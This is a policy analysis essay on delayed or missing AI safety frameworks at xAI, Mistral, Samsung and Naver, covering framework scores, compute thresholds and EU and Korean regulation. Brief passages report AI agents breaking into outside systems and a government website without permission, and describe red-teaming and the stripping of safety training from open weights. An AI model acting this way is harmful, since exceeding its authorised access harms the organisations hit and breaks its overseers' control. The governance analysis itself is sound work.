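The changes between the two versions are more informative than the delay. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places. In February, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately of certain threats. By August, it said only that it might give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications and might notify law enforcement. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds.

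xAI kept two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. These conditions concern refusal and honesty, so a model could become far more capable of helping with a weapon and still meet both. METR nevertheless counts xAI among the nine developers with capability thresholds, citing a passage in which xAI (2025) refers to quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize".

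xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in July 2025, between the draft and the final version. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the thresholds in the February draft. xAI also released it without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, despite having committed to share evaluation results.

xAI appears to have dropped thresholds that one of its models had just passed, though there are more innocent possible explanations. The thresholds may have been badly chosen, and the draft did not cover Grok 4 if that model was already in development in February. In the final version, xAI also cites independent tests in which its models performed worse than a human professional at realistic cyberattacks.

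xAI made weaker promises in August than in February. This fits better with a reluctance to be bound by test results than with the capacity explanation, because a company that had become better at testing should have been able to make firmer promises. Limited capacity could explain the delay itself if xAI needed until August to arrange the SecureBio benchmark and the outside cyber tests, which would fit the prediction that developers with moderate evaluation capacity publish late.

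xAI was more punctual when the law required a framework. xAI (2025) dated its next one 31 December, the day before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. By 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) had a version that uses terms from the EU's Code of Practice. Revising a framework is easier than writing the first one, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, the timing suggests that xAI could produce a framework by a fixed date when missing it might bring a fine.

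### What the scores say about cost

Another way to judge how much publishing demands of a company is to look at the quality of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0 percent, for something the company doesn't mention, to 100 percent. They weighted the criteria by importance and averaged the scores within four areas, which count equally towards the total. One area, risk analysis and evaluation, includes thresholds and the maximum acceptable risk. Another, risk governance, covers who decides and who checks.

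| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
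| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The bottom row combines the highest score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion. A developer that copied every best practice from its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median.

Wealth doesn't guarantee a good score. Microsoft and Amazon have enormous resources but score at the median, only seven points above Magic. G42 outscores Google DeepMind, although the researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they did the study, helped G42 write its framework.

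A shortage of expertise seems least plausible as an explanation for gaps in governance. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal audits, so an AI company can copy them without any new science. Yet eight of the twelve frameworks score zero for an executive risk officer, and seven, including Amazon's, score zero for internal audit, though Amazon presumably knows how to run one. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the frameworks' best practices combined score only 39 percent. The researchers suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet, in which case every developer lacks capacity to some degree.

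The low scores show that a framework produced with few resources would have been enough, since outside trackers accepted one that scores 8 percent. The scores don't measure the resources the companies actually used, because Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of each framework, against a deliberately aspirational standard. A company that tests its models thoroughly but describes the tests badly would score poorly.

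The 54 percent figure is also a better guide to how hard a framework is to write than to how hard it is to carry out. Companies outside the five leading developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. One interpretation in the study is that these companies feel less pressure to do what they promise, which makes ambitious promises easier to publish. It could be very expensive for a developer to keep every promise it copied.

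### Refusing to promise what one cannot do

That possibility is the best defence of the capacity explanation. A company without evaluators may be able to write a framework in a few weeks but decline to publish promises it doesn't know how to keep. On this view, its silence is more honest than xAI's pledge to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues penalise this kind of caution by giving "we may consider" a lower score than "we will".

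Deferring the evaluations, as Magic did, only partly answers this. Magic's promise to halt development carried little risk while its models were far below the 50 percent mark. A company just under the mark, with nobody to build the evaluations, would risk its next product by making the same promise. The expected cost of the promise is roughly the chance of reaching the mark multiplied by the cost of hiring evaluators in time or stopping work. The reply is therefore strongest for companies with capable models and few evaluators, and weak for companies with small models, which might never have to act on the promise.

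Breaking a specific promise also has more serious consequences now. In early 2025 a developer mostly risked embarrassment, as xAI did when it missed its own deadline in May. Under Senate Bill 53, a large developer can now be fined for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer therefore has more reason to object to a detailed framework now than before the Paris deadline.

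But the signatories of the Seoul commitments had already promised to publish a framework. A company that doubted its ability to evaluate models could have stayed out, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did. After signing, it could still have published a framework it could keep to, as Cohere did when it explained why it was not committing to catastrophic-risk evaluations.

The capacity explanation for a missing framework would be stronger with evidence that a company tried to write one and gave up because it lacked the expertise, or rejected specific promises because it could not do the testing they required. Such a company would have had little reason to hide this, since admitting to a shortage of evaluators is less embarrassing than appearing to have ignored a public promise.

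## Mistral in France

Mistral AI is a French start-up, founded in April 2023, that sells language models to businesses and governments and releases the weights of many of them. It has the most capable models of the Western signatories without a published framework. Its wealth counts against the evaluation capacity explanation. There is more support for the explanations based on home-government pressure and business model, because Mistral has ties to the French state and releases open weights.

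The Future of Life Institute listed Mistral's framework as unpublished on 3 June 2026, and Mistral does not appear to have published one since. It has released other safety-related work. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) describes a small open-weight model that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether content breaks a policy written in plain language. In October, Mistral released its largest model, Mistral Large 4, along with safety test results. In November, it signed a declaration on AI safety at the French president's invitation. None of these is a safety framework, because none commits Mistral to act when a model reaches a stated level of danger.

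### What Mistral tested before releasing Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. In between, it had cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities red-team a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This is good practice because testers who keep getting refusals learn little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

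The schedule is less reassuring, because Mistral announced on 6 October, while red-teaming was still going on, that it would release the weights by the end of the month. It could have postponed the release if the testers had found something alarming, but it had not publicly promised to. With a safety framework, Mistral would have stated in advance which findings would stop the release.

Mistral also kept training Large 4 during the testing. After the preview, it gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 28 to 41 percent. Anyone who tested only the preview therefore tested a weaker model than the one the public can now download. Mistral measured refusals again and may also have had its partners test the final version.

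According to Mistral, the Large 4 preview ranked among the top five models in the world on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds and fixes security flaws in real software. It scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test in the index that requires reproducing a known vulnerability and then patching it. It also solved 93 percent of the 40 security competition challenges in Cybench.

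Mistral presents these scores as good news for defenders, but attackers also need to confirm that a flaw is real before they can use it. Under METR's template for developers behind the frontier, a high score on finding vulnerabilities would call for fuller evaluations. Mistral already had the kind of results a framework would use, but it had not set a threshold for them or said what would happen if a model crossed it.

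### Why a refusal rate does not measure danger

Mistral reports that the released model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate among the open models Mistral tested. The requests come from three public benchmarks, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. In the same comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51 percent.

A refusal test measures how often a model declines to help, while a dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much it can help when it doesn't decline, so evaluators usually remove or bypass the refusals before the second kind of test. A model that can't write a working attack is less dangerous than one that can, even if the first refuses only half of all malicious requests and the second refuses nearly all of them. The gap between 96.6 and 51 percent therefore doesn't show which model would be more useful to a criminal.

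The refusal rate also overstates the protection, because an attacker can try again. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 3.4 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.966^20, or about 50 percent. Real attempts aren't independent. Large 4 may refuse some requests however the user words them, while a skilled attacker will do better than random rephrasing. But the calculation shows why a safety team would want to know how well the model resists repeated attempts.

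With open weights, the attacker doesn't have to persist. In *Le Chonk on the Scales*, an outside assessment named after the model's nickname, Maier (2026) points out that anyone with the weights can remove the safety training by fine-tuning, and that the refusal figures don't measure this. Maier also reports that Mistral saw some cyber misuse in live traffic and was adjusting its guardrails, which it can do on its own servers but not on copies that people have already downloaded.

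An open-weight developer most needs to measure what its model can do without safeguards, and Mistral's red-teamers were in a position to do this, at least for cyberattacks. The red-teaming and refusal results that Mistral highlighted do not cover biological weapons.

### Money and staff

According to its timeline, Mistral hired its 100th employee on 30 September 2024, more than four months before the Paris deadline. Magic, which already had a policy, had reported a staff of 23 a month earlier. Mistral closed its fourth funding round in September 2025. The Oman Observer reports that Mistral was valued at about $13.4 billion that year and had a €4 billion investment strategy that includes a new data centre at Les Ulis, near Paris.

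So Mistral could afford to write a framework and hire outside evaluators. In October it organised tests with security companies and public authorities in several weeks. Free help with drafting was also available, including METR's example framework in French.

A narrower version of the capacity explanation is harder to rule out. Mistral might have had good security engineers in early 2025 but nobody who understood biological weapons, and it might have been unwilling to set thresholds in a field it couldn't judge. That could explain a delay of some months, but it explains much less convincingly why Mistral still had no framework almost two years later, after it had paid for a cluster of several thousand advanced chips.

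### What the French government wanted

In November 2023, during Mistral's first year, France joined Germany and Italy in a paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. The EU was then negotiating the final text of the AI Act. The three governments wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of their models, with no sanctions at first. Mistral also argued against strict rules for these models. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022. The negotiators kept binding duties in that December's deal but reserved the heaviest for models with systemic risk.

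The common account of this history, in which a government protects its national champion, has a good deal of truth in it but doesn't straightforwardly explain Mistral's missing framework. France opposed binding law and proposed self-regulation through public documents instead. The Seoul commitments were a promise of that kind, so if the French government wanted to show that voluntary rules work, it had good reason to want Mistral to keep its commitment.

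France also hosted the summit that served as the deadline, naming it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. The summit was also a good opportunity for the government to ask Mistral, the country's leading developer, for its framework. The government may have asked in private, but there is no public sign that it did, or that Mistral faced any consequences in France for arriving without one.

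France had set up INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, ten days before the summit. The institute coordinates existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria. It has no power to demand a framework from a company. Mistral could, however, consult public evaluators in its own country, which makes a lack of expertise a less plausible excuse. Some of these bodies may have been among the state authorities that tested Large 4.

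The French state has some leverage as a customer. Mistral supplies the French military, as the Oman Observer notes. France and Germany have also announced that their administrations will use a joint product from Mistral and the German software company SAP. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, expected "several hundred million euros" in revenue from the partnership, according to French Tech Journal. Either government could have made a published framework a condition of the contract. But governments also depend on Mistral, because those that want an alternative to American suppliers have few other choices.

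French policy on safety became more active in late 2026. On 9 November, Macron hosted a meeting that produced the declaration in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories pledge to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The declaration cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ten AI companies signed the Paris Call. Five of them had also signed in Seoul: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral. Mistral was the only one of the five without a published framework. Google and Meta, which do have frameworks, did not sign the Paris Call. Signing a declaration is evidently a poor guide to whether a company publishes a framework. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and the signatories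 did not agree on shared limits for risk.

Mistral's signature suggests that it responds when the French president asks for something in public, which fits the milder version of the home-state explanation. But signing required very little of the company. Whether it now publishes a framework is a better test, and less than a month has passed. Macron has meanwhile kept up the industrial side of his policy. On 2 December, the Élysée issued the *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), a declaration on competitiveness, and announced a public-private initiative for European research on sovereign AI.

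### How much compute Large 4 took

European law puts more formal pressure on Mistral than France does, but the heaviest duties depend on whether a model poses systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. Mistral has not disclosed how much compute it used, as is usual for the company. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave Mistral zero on each of the first 25 indicators for an earlier model, Medium 3, including training data, compute and hardware.

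For Large 4, Mistral has published enough for a rough estimate. The model has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. By the usual rule of thumb, each training token therefore takes 6 × 49 billion, or 2.94 × 10^11, operations. The number of tokens needed to reach each threshold follows by division:

- **10^25 FLOP (EU):** 10^25 ÷ (2.94 × 10^11) ≈ 34 trillion tokens
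- **10^26 FLOP (California and South Korea):** 10^26 ÷ (2.94 × 10^11) ≈ 340 trillion tokens

Maier puts the active parameters at 52 billion if the input and output layers count, which lowers the first result to about 32 trillion tokens. Counting total instead of active parameters makes a far larger difference. If the model used all of its roughly 1.05 trillion parameters for every token, it would reach the European threshold after only 1.6 trillion tokens.

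A training set of 34 trillion tokens is large but not unusual. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. A set of 340 trillion would be extraordinary.

The hardware provides a second way to estimate the total. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The calculation below assumes that each chip can do at most 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and that all 3,800 ran without a break. Mistral has not published its utilisation, the share of that maximum speed that a training run achieves in practice, so the table gives three assumed values. The number of days is the threshold divided by the operations the cluster completes in a day.

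| Assumed utilisation | Operations per day | Days to reach 10^25 | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^23 | 61 | 609 |
| 30% | 2.5 × 10^23 | 41 | 406 |
| 40% | 3.3 × 10^23 | 30 | 305 |

Even at the lowest utilisation, two months on this cluster would have been enough to reach or nearly reach the European threshold. Reaching the Californian threshold of 10^26 would have taken most of a year even at 40 percent utilisation. Training at 8-bit precision could halve these times. Large 4 therefore probably exceeds the European threshold and probably falls well short of the Californian one. The conclusion about the European threshold is less certain, because Mistral might have trained for only a few weeks or used part of the cluster for other work. Later reinforcement learning added an unknown amount to the total.

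Only the Californian law would force Mistral to publish its framework. On these estimates, the law could apply to Mistral's next model only if that model used several times as much compute as Large 4.

### How a framework could exist unseen

Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, according to *Mistral AI*, an entry in Europe Alternatives' directory of European software. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter, which includes the commitment to write a safety framework, applies only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". In a statement on the Code, artificialintelligenceact.eu gives three examples of such models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A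 signatory with no models in that group doesn't have to write a safety framework.

If Large 4 poses systemic risk in the legal sense, Mistral had to meet a tight schedule. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), after notifying the Commission that its model meets the threshold, a signatory has four weeks to finalise a framework, and must do so at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the complete, unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the public preview counts as putting the model on the market, Mistral would have had to finish its framework by 22 September 2026 and deliver it by 29 September.

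Under the Code, the framework would have to set out measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of the company's models has yet reached, a forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far, and the measures that apply at each tier. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the framework has to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, for owning it, for support and monitoring, and for checking that the system works, and that the company has to give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power. A company that complied with all this would have largely solved the problem that the capacity explanation describes.

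Signatories can share the full text of their framework with the AI Office without publishing it. They should publish a summary when that is needed to reduce risks, but they can skip it when a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", which roughly means that it is no riskier than a suitable model already on the market.

There are therefore at least three possibilities, and Mistral or the Commission could settle which is true with a brief statement. Mistral may have told the Commission that Large 4 poses no systemic risk, or the model may not have crossed the threshold. In either case, Mistral might have no framework because it considers one irrelevant. It may instead have given the AI Office a full framework and decided that it didn't owe the public a summary, though that wouldn't explain why it won't show the framework to anyone else. Or it may owe the AI Office a framework that it hasn't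 delivered.

A confidential framework would fit the way Mistral treats information about its training, though it would be odd for a company that prides itself on openness. Mistral's help pages state that it doesn't communicate about its datasets. It gives away its finished models but withholds most of the documents about how it made them. A general habit of secrecy might explain the missing framework about as well as any worry about safety commitments, and it is difficult for outsiders to tell which is the reason.

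### What changed on 2 August 2026

The Commission had no power to enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Large 4 came out two months after enforcement began and gets no grace period.

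The Commission used the new powers within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in late August that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine, and breaches of the Act can cost up to 3 percent of annual turnover. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, would not name the developers it had asked. Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it was one of them.

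Even a confirmed absence from the list would mean little, because Virkkunen explained that the Commission had not written to every provider, as it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first investigation to become public, which concerned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. It would be natural for a small office to begin with companies that have had a serious incident, but the strongest European pressure has therefore so far fallen on developers that had already published frameworks.

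Because Large 4's weights are open, the Commission's evaluators can download the model and test it without Mistral's cooperation. But if they found a severe danger, they could not get the copies back, which makes some of the Commission's powers nearly useless. The Commission would have to act before release, and for that it depends on the framework and on the report that a developer must submit beforehand. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is in a weak position here too, because providers still partly decide what counts as frontier, as safe and as a conclusive test.

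The new powers provide an imperfect test of the home-state explanation, because if Mistral publishes a framework in the coming months, the influence could plausibly have come from either Brussels or Paris. A summary that used the Code's terms and structure would suggest Brussels, while one that Mistral presented as its contribution to the Paris Call would suggest the French president.

### Selling fewer refusals

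Large 4 scored higher than any other model on the test of reproducing and patching vulnerabilities, partly because some of its rivals refuse the task. Mistral explains that several leading closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, score near zero for this reason. It presents this as an advantage for its customers, because a security team dealing with an attack needs a supplier whose safety filter won't block its work and who can't cut off its access halfway through.

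This argument is reasonable, because defenders do have to reproduce flaws, and an overcautious filter can leave them worse off than their attackers, who may have found a way around it. Mistral also says its model can tell legitimate work from malicious requests, and cites the 96.6 percent refusal rate as evidence. Still, the company advertises the same model as refusing less than its closed rivals do and more than its open ones do.

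Mistral's wider sales pitch is "sovereign" AI, in which customers pay for the assurance that nobody else can take the model away. A customer downloads the weights, runs the model on its own machines or on a European cloud, adapts it and applies its own rules. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the target market as businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

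A safety framework conflicts with Mistral's business model of releasing model weights openly. METR's example framework bans the open release of dangerous models' weights. If Mistral adopted that ban, it would have to give up the main feature of its product for any such model. OpenAI would only need stronger filters on a service it already controls.

This is the best case for a business explanation of Mistral's silence, but it has three weaknesses. The first is timing. In February 2025, Mistral's models were much weaker than Large 4, so a promise to withhold a truly dangerous model would have seemed unlikely to hurt its business soon. Such a promise conflicts more with Mistral's sales now, so the business explanation accounts better for why Mistral still has no framework than for why it missed the deadline.

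Meta, which releases open weights, and Cohere, which has private business customers, both published safety frameworks. Mistral could have copied Cohere's approach, which left out catastrophic-risk thresholds, at very little commercial risk.

Mistral has other ways to earn money from a model. Maier explains that the licence lets most users run and modify Large 4 for free, but a company needs a commercial licence to offer it to others as a service. Mistral also hosts the model itself and sells customised versions. Keeping one dangerous model on its own servers would damage Mistral's reputation for openness, but the company could still earn money from it.

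### Mensch on the "negligence" of rivals

In a CNBC interview on 29 September 2026, a week before the preview of Large 4, Mensch called the American debate on AI safety "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *A cover for the negligence*). He said that companies need systems that can contain AI agents, which may do unexpected things when they have many tools, and that Mistral gives its business customers ways to monitor theirs. Mistral had no plans to slow down. Mensch considered the American labs' lead "not extremely large" and expected Mistral's next generation of models to close much of it.

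He had some grounds for the accusation. The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model that failed its safety standards. Earlier that month, one of OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government website without permission. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Both companies had published frameworks long before, so someone who already doubted the value of frameworks could reasonably take these events as confirmation.

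But accusing a rival of negligence is awkward for a company without a framework. The charge implies that the rival fell short of some standard of care, and developers publish frameworks to tell outsiders which standard they accept. People could criticise OpenAI for breaking its own rules because they could read them, but they can't hold Mistral to its rules in the same way.

It is hard to tell how far Mensch's position is a sincere belief and how far it is a sales argument, because it suits Mistral's business. If the main danger comes from badly contained agents, customers need monitoring tools and control over their own systems, which Mistral sells, whereas if it comes from the model's own capabilities, the remedy might be to withhold the weights. The interview also helped Mistral because it was raising capital for more compute and would not have wanted investors to expect a slowdown. Its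 policy proposals suit its business too. In its European playbook of April 2026, Mistral asked governments to simplify regulation "without sacrificing values".

The most useful evidence would be a case in which Mistral gave something up because of the belief, and there are a few small ones. Mistral restricted the version of Large 4 with reduced moderation to vetted partners, although some other customers would presumably have paid for it, and it held back the weights for three weeks while others tested the model. These choices suggest that it takes misuse by outsiders seriously. They don't show that Mensch would give up a major release for safety, and the extra training during those three weeks also made the wait commercially useful.

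Both readings predict roughly the same behaviour while Mistral trails the leaders. They would predict different behaviour if testers found that a future model could give a non-expert real help with a weapon. Someone who sincerely thought the danger exaggerated should then change his mind and keep the weights private, whereas a company motivated mainly by sales would look for reasons to doubt the test.

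## Samsung and Naver in South Korea

South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, has two signatories and so allows a comparison that France does not. Naver, which runs the country's leading search engine, published a safety framework for frontier models in June 2024. Samsung Electronics published a framework for on-device AI in February 2025. In July 2026 Naver issued a new framework that has more in common with Samsung's than with its own first one, so the contrast between the two companies is now less clear.

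### Naver's rule against deployment

The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* dates Naver's first safety framework to 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the company signed in Seoul, and calls it the first attempt of its kind in South Korea.

The English version of Naver (2024) names two risks: loss of control, which it defines as AI systems causing the severe disempowerment of the human species, and misuse, with biochemical weapons as the main example. To catch loss of control early, Naver planned to evaluate frontier systems every three months, and sooner if performance rose sixfold. A sixfold rise means little on most benchmarks because scores are capped at 100 percent, and Naver suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator instead.

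To address misuse, Naver sorts AI systems by purpose (general or special) and by need for safety guardrails (low or high). It releases general-purpose systems with a low need and monitors them afterwards, but withholds those with a high need until it has added safeguards. It releases special-purpose systems with a low need only to authorised users and does not deploy those with a high need. A working group decides which problems to take to the board, which makes the final decision.

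Naver doesn't say which test result would move a system from low to high "need", so the rule against deployment depends on a judgment that outsiders can't check. Naver also schedules quarterly reviews but doesn't state what happens if one finds something alarming. These gaps explain the mixed marks from outside assessors. METR credits Naver with conditions for halting deployment and an evaluation schedule, but Naver's is the only one of the twelve frameworks in which METR found no measures to protect model weights. Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90 percent for evaluation frequency and 90 percent for board oversight, but 10 percent for its policy on halting development.

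### Samsung's framework for devices

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and undated. Samsung's *AI Ethics* web page, last updated in June 2026, connects the framework's announcement to the Paris summit of February 2025, so the framework came out on time.

Samsung describes one process for keeping records of data and models and another for evaluating safety. In the safety evaluation, staff run public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and a red team attacks the model in an isolated environment. The work has four phases: evaluators and developers agree on possible threats, design tests for them, run the tests alongside reference models, and plan a re-assessment to check that the developers have fixed the problems found. Fixes might include retraining the model or choosing a safer one.

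Samsung's procedure is sensible for a product team, and in some respects Samsung describes its testing in more detail than Naver does. But Samsung doesn't name any catastrophic risk in it or set a level at which a model would be too dangerous to release.

| | Naver, June 2024 | Samsung, February 2025 | Naver, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier models | On-device AI | AI services |
| Risks | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Toxicity, bias, falsehood, unreliability, privacy, malicious attacks | Harm to life and physical safety, economic harm, unjust discrimination |
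| Thresholds | No capability thresholds; low or high need for guardrails | None | No capability thresholds; low or high impact |
| Evaluation schedule | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | "Periodical", with no interval | Before and after launch, with no interval |
| Halting rule | No deployment of special-purpose systems with a high need for guardrails | None; retraining or a safer model are options | None; Naver judges whether a service meets its standards |

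### Does Samsung's document meet the Seoul terms?

The best argument that Samsung's account satisfies the commitments is that they apply only to frontier models. If Samsung has none, it had no intolerable risks to set thresholds for, yet it still published an account of its safety work. The account also covers several things the signatories promised, including risk assessment before release, internal responsibilities and adversarial testing. Choosing a safer model in place of a faulty one is also a modest form of declining to deploy.

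Samsung would have a stronger case if it had made this argument itself, but it left out severe risks without comment. Cohere also declined to set thresholds for catastrophic risks, but it explained why. The signatories promised a framework for severe risks, and a document that mentions none can't reasonably count as one.

Samsung may not have been trying to write the kind of framework required by the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Its ethics page says that it joined the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" in May 2024 and fulfilled it, partly by announcing the framework. That pledge was separate from the Commitments and broader, though made the same week. The page doesn't mention the Commitments, although Samsung Electronics is listed as a signatory. The staff who wrote the framework may have been working from the pledge, or Samsung may have preferred to be judged by the easier of the two. Its drafts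 or emails would show which, but nobody outside the company has seen them.

### Did Samsung lack evaluators?

Naver published a fuller safety framework than Samsung Electronics, even though Samsung's 2024 revenue of about 300 trillion won was roughly 28 times Naver's 10.7 trillion. Overall resources therefore don't explain the difference.

The capacity explanation could still hold if Samsung lacked one particular kind of specialist. Naver was an early developer of large language models, and it had an internal red team for HyperCLOVA X, its main model, by April 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. That month it held a public contest in which participants tried to make language models produce harmful content in seven areas, including cyberattacks and discrimination. It had also built Korean datasets for testing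 social bias.

But Samsung also had a red team, at least by the time it published its framework. Most of the testing Naver has described is the same kind that Samsung does. A bias dataset doesn't show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Neither company's framework describes a dangerous-capability evaluation, so it is quite possible that both lacked people who could run one.

Naver published its framework in 2024 despite any shortage of specialists. The document consists largely of a review schedule, a four-box table and a reporting line to the board, none of which requires expertise in biology to write. Samsung already had a similar reporting line, from an AI governance council to a committee chaired by the chief executive. Samsung could have quickly copied Naver's document, which had been public for eight months.

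### What the Korean government asked for

The South Korean government announced the Seoul commitments together with Britain, so Samsung and Naver had made their promise to their own government. It gained further chances to press them when an AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state research institute. The institute's researchers publish guidance for companies, such as 최, 송 and colleagues' *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, a Korean guide to the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Basic Act has since given the institute a legal basis. But the institute's advice puts little pressure on companies, and there is no public sign that officials told Samsung its document fell short.

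The Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires little more of either company. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the science ministry designed it mainly to help the domestic industry grow. A company is fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), which Samsung took in as revenue about every three seconds in 2024.

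When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met all three conditions for the safety duties on the most powerful AI. Some models may still have passed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, since that is only one of the three conditions.

The detailed rules were still a draft in August 2026. BSA complains that the draft leaves unclear whether the duties apply to a model or to a system built on it, which matters to a company like Samsung that puts another developer's model in its phones. Under the draft, a company that modifies a model enough to bring it within the law would take on all the duties, including making a first report to the ministry within 24 hours of discovering a safety incident.

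### Korean models and the compute threshold

Korean developers have published too little to determine exactly whether training any of their models took 10^26 operations or more, but the models' sizes allow a reasonable estimate. The table uses the usual rule of thumb for training compute and assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
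|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X Seed 4B | Naver | 4 billion | about 4,200 trillion |
| Solar Open2 250B | Upstage | 250 billion | about 67 trillion |
| Next HyperCLOVA X, in development in June 2026 | Naver | 500 billion | about 33 trillion |

Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) lists four models from the government's national AI project, including Solar Open2, as entries in a database of notable AI models. Neither Samsung nor Naver built any of the four.

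Only the planned HyperCLOVA X looks close, since 33 trillion tokens is a normal amount of training data for a large model. But that figure assumes the model uses every parameter, which it probably won't. According to 현 (2026), in *[단독]네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*, Naver wants to compete with Chinese developers on performance for the price, and large models that are cheap to run usually activate only a small share of their parameters. If the share were a tenth, Naver would need about 330 trillion tokens.

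Naver's hardware supports the same conclusion. 장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것*, reports that Naver is devoting 4,000 of its own graphics processors, worth about 200 billion won, to a single security model. Mistral trained Large 4 on a cluster of about the same size. If Naver's chips are as fast as Mistral's and run at 30 percent of their maximum speed, they would need more than a year to perform 10^26 operations.

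So probably no Korean model has reached the threshold, and the strictest part of Korean law has not yet applied to any developer in Korea. That could change. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) describes reports that the science ministry is considering a special company to build a frontier model. The ministry says it hasn't decided. If it goes ahead, it would be funding the first Korean model likely to require a risk management plan, which the company would have to submit to the ministry.

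### Why a phone model stays below most thresholds

Samsung builds its own language models under the name Gauss, which it introduced in November 2023. The second generation came a year later in three sizes, and Samsung designed the smallest to run on devices. Samsung's phones also use models from other companies, including Google's Gemini. TelecomLive's *Samsung doubles down on on-device AI in smartphone push* reported in June 2026 that the company now plans to let phone users choose between several models, some from third parties.

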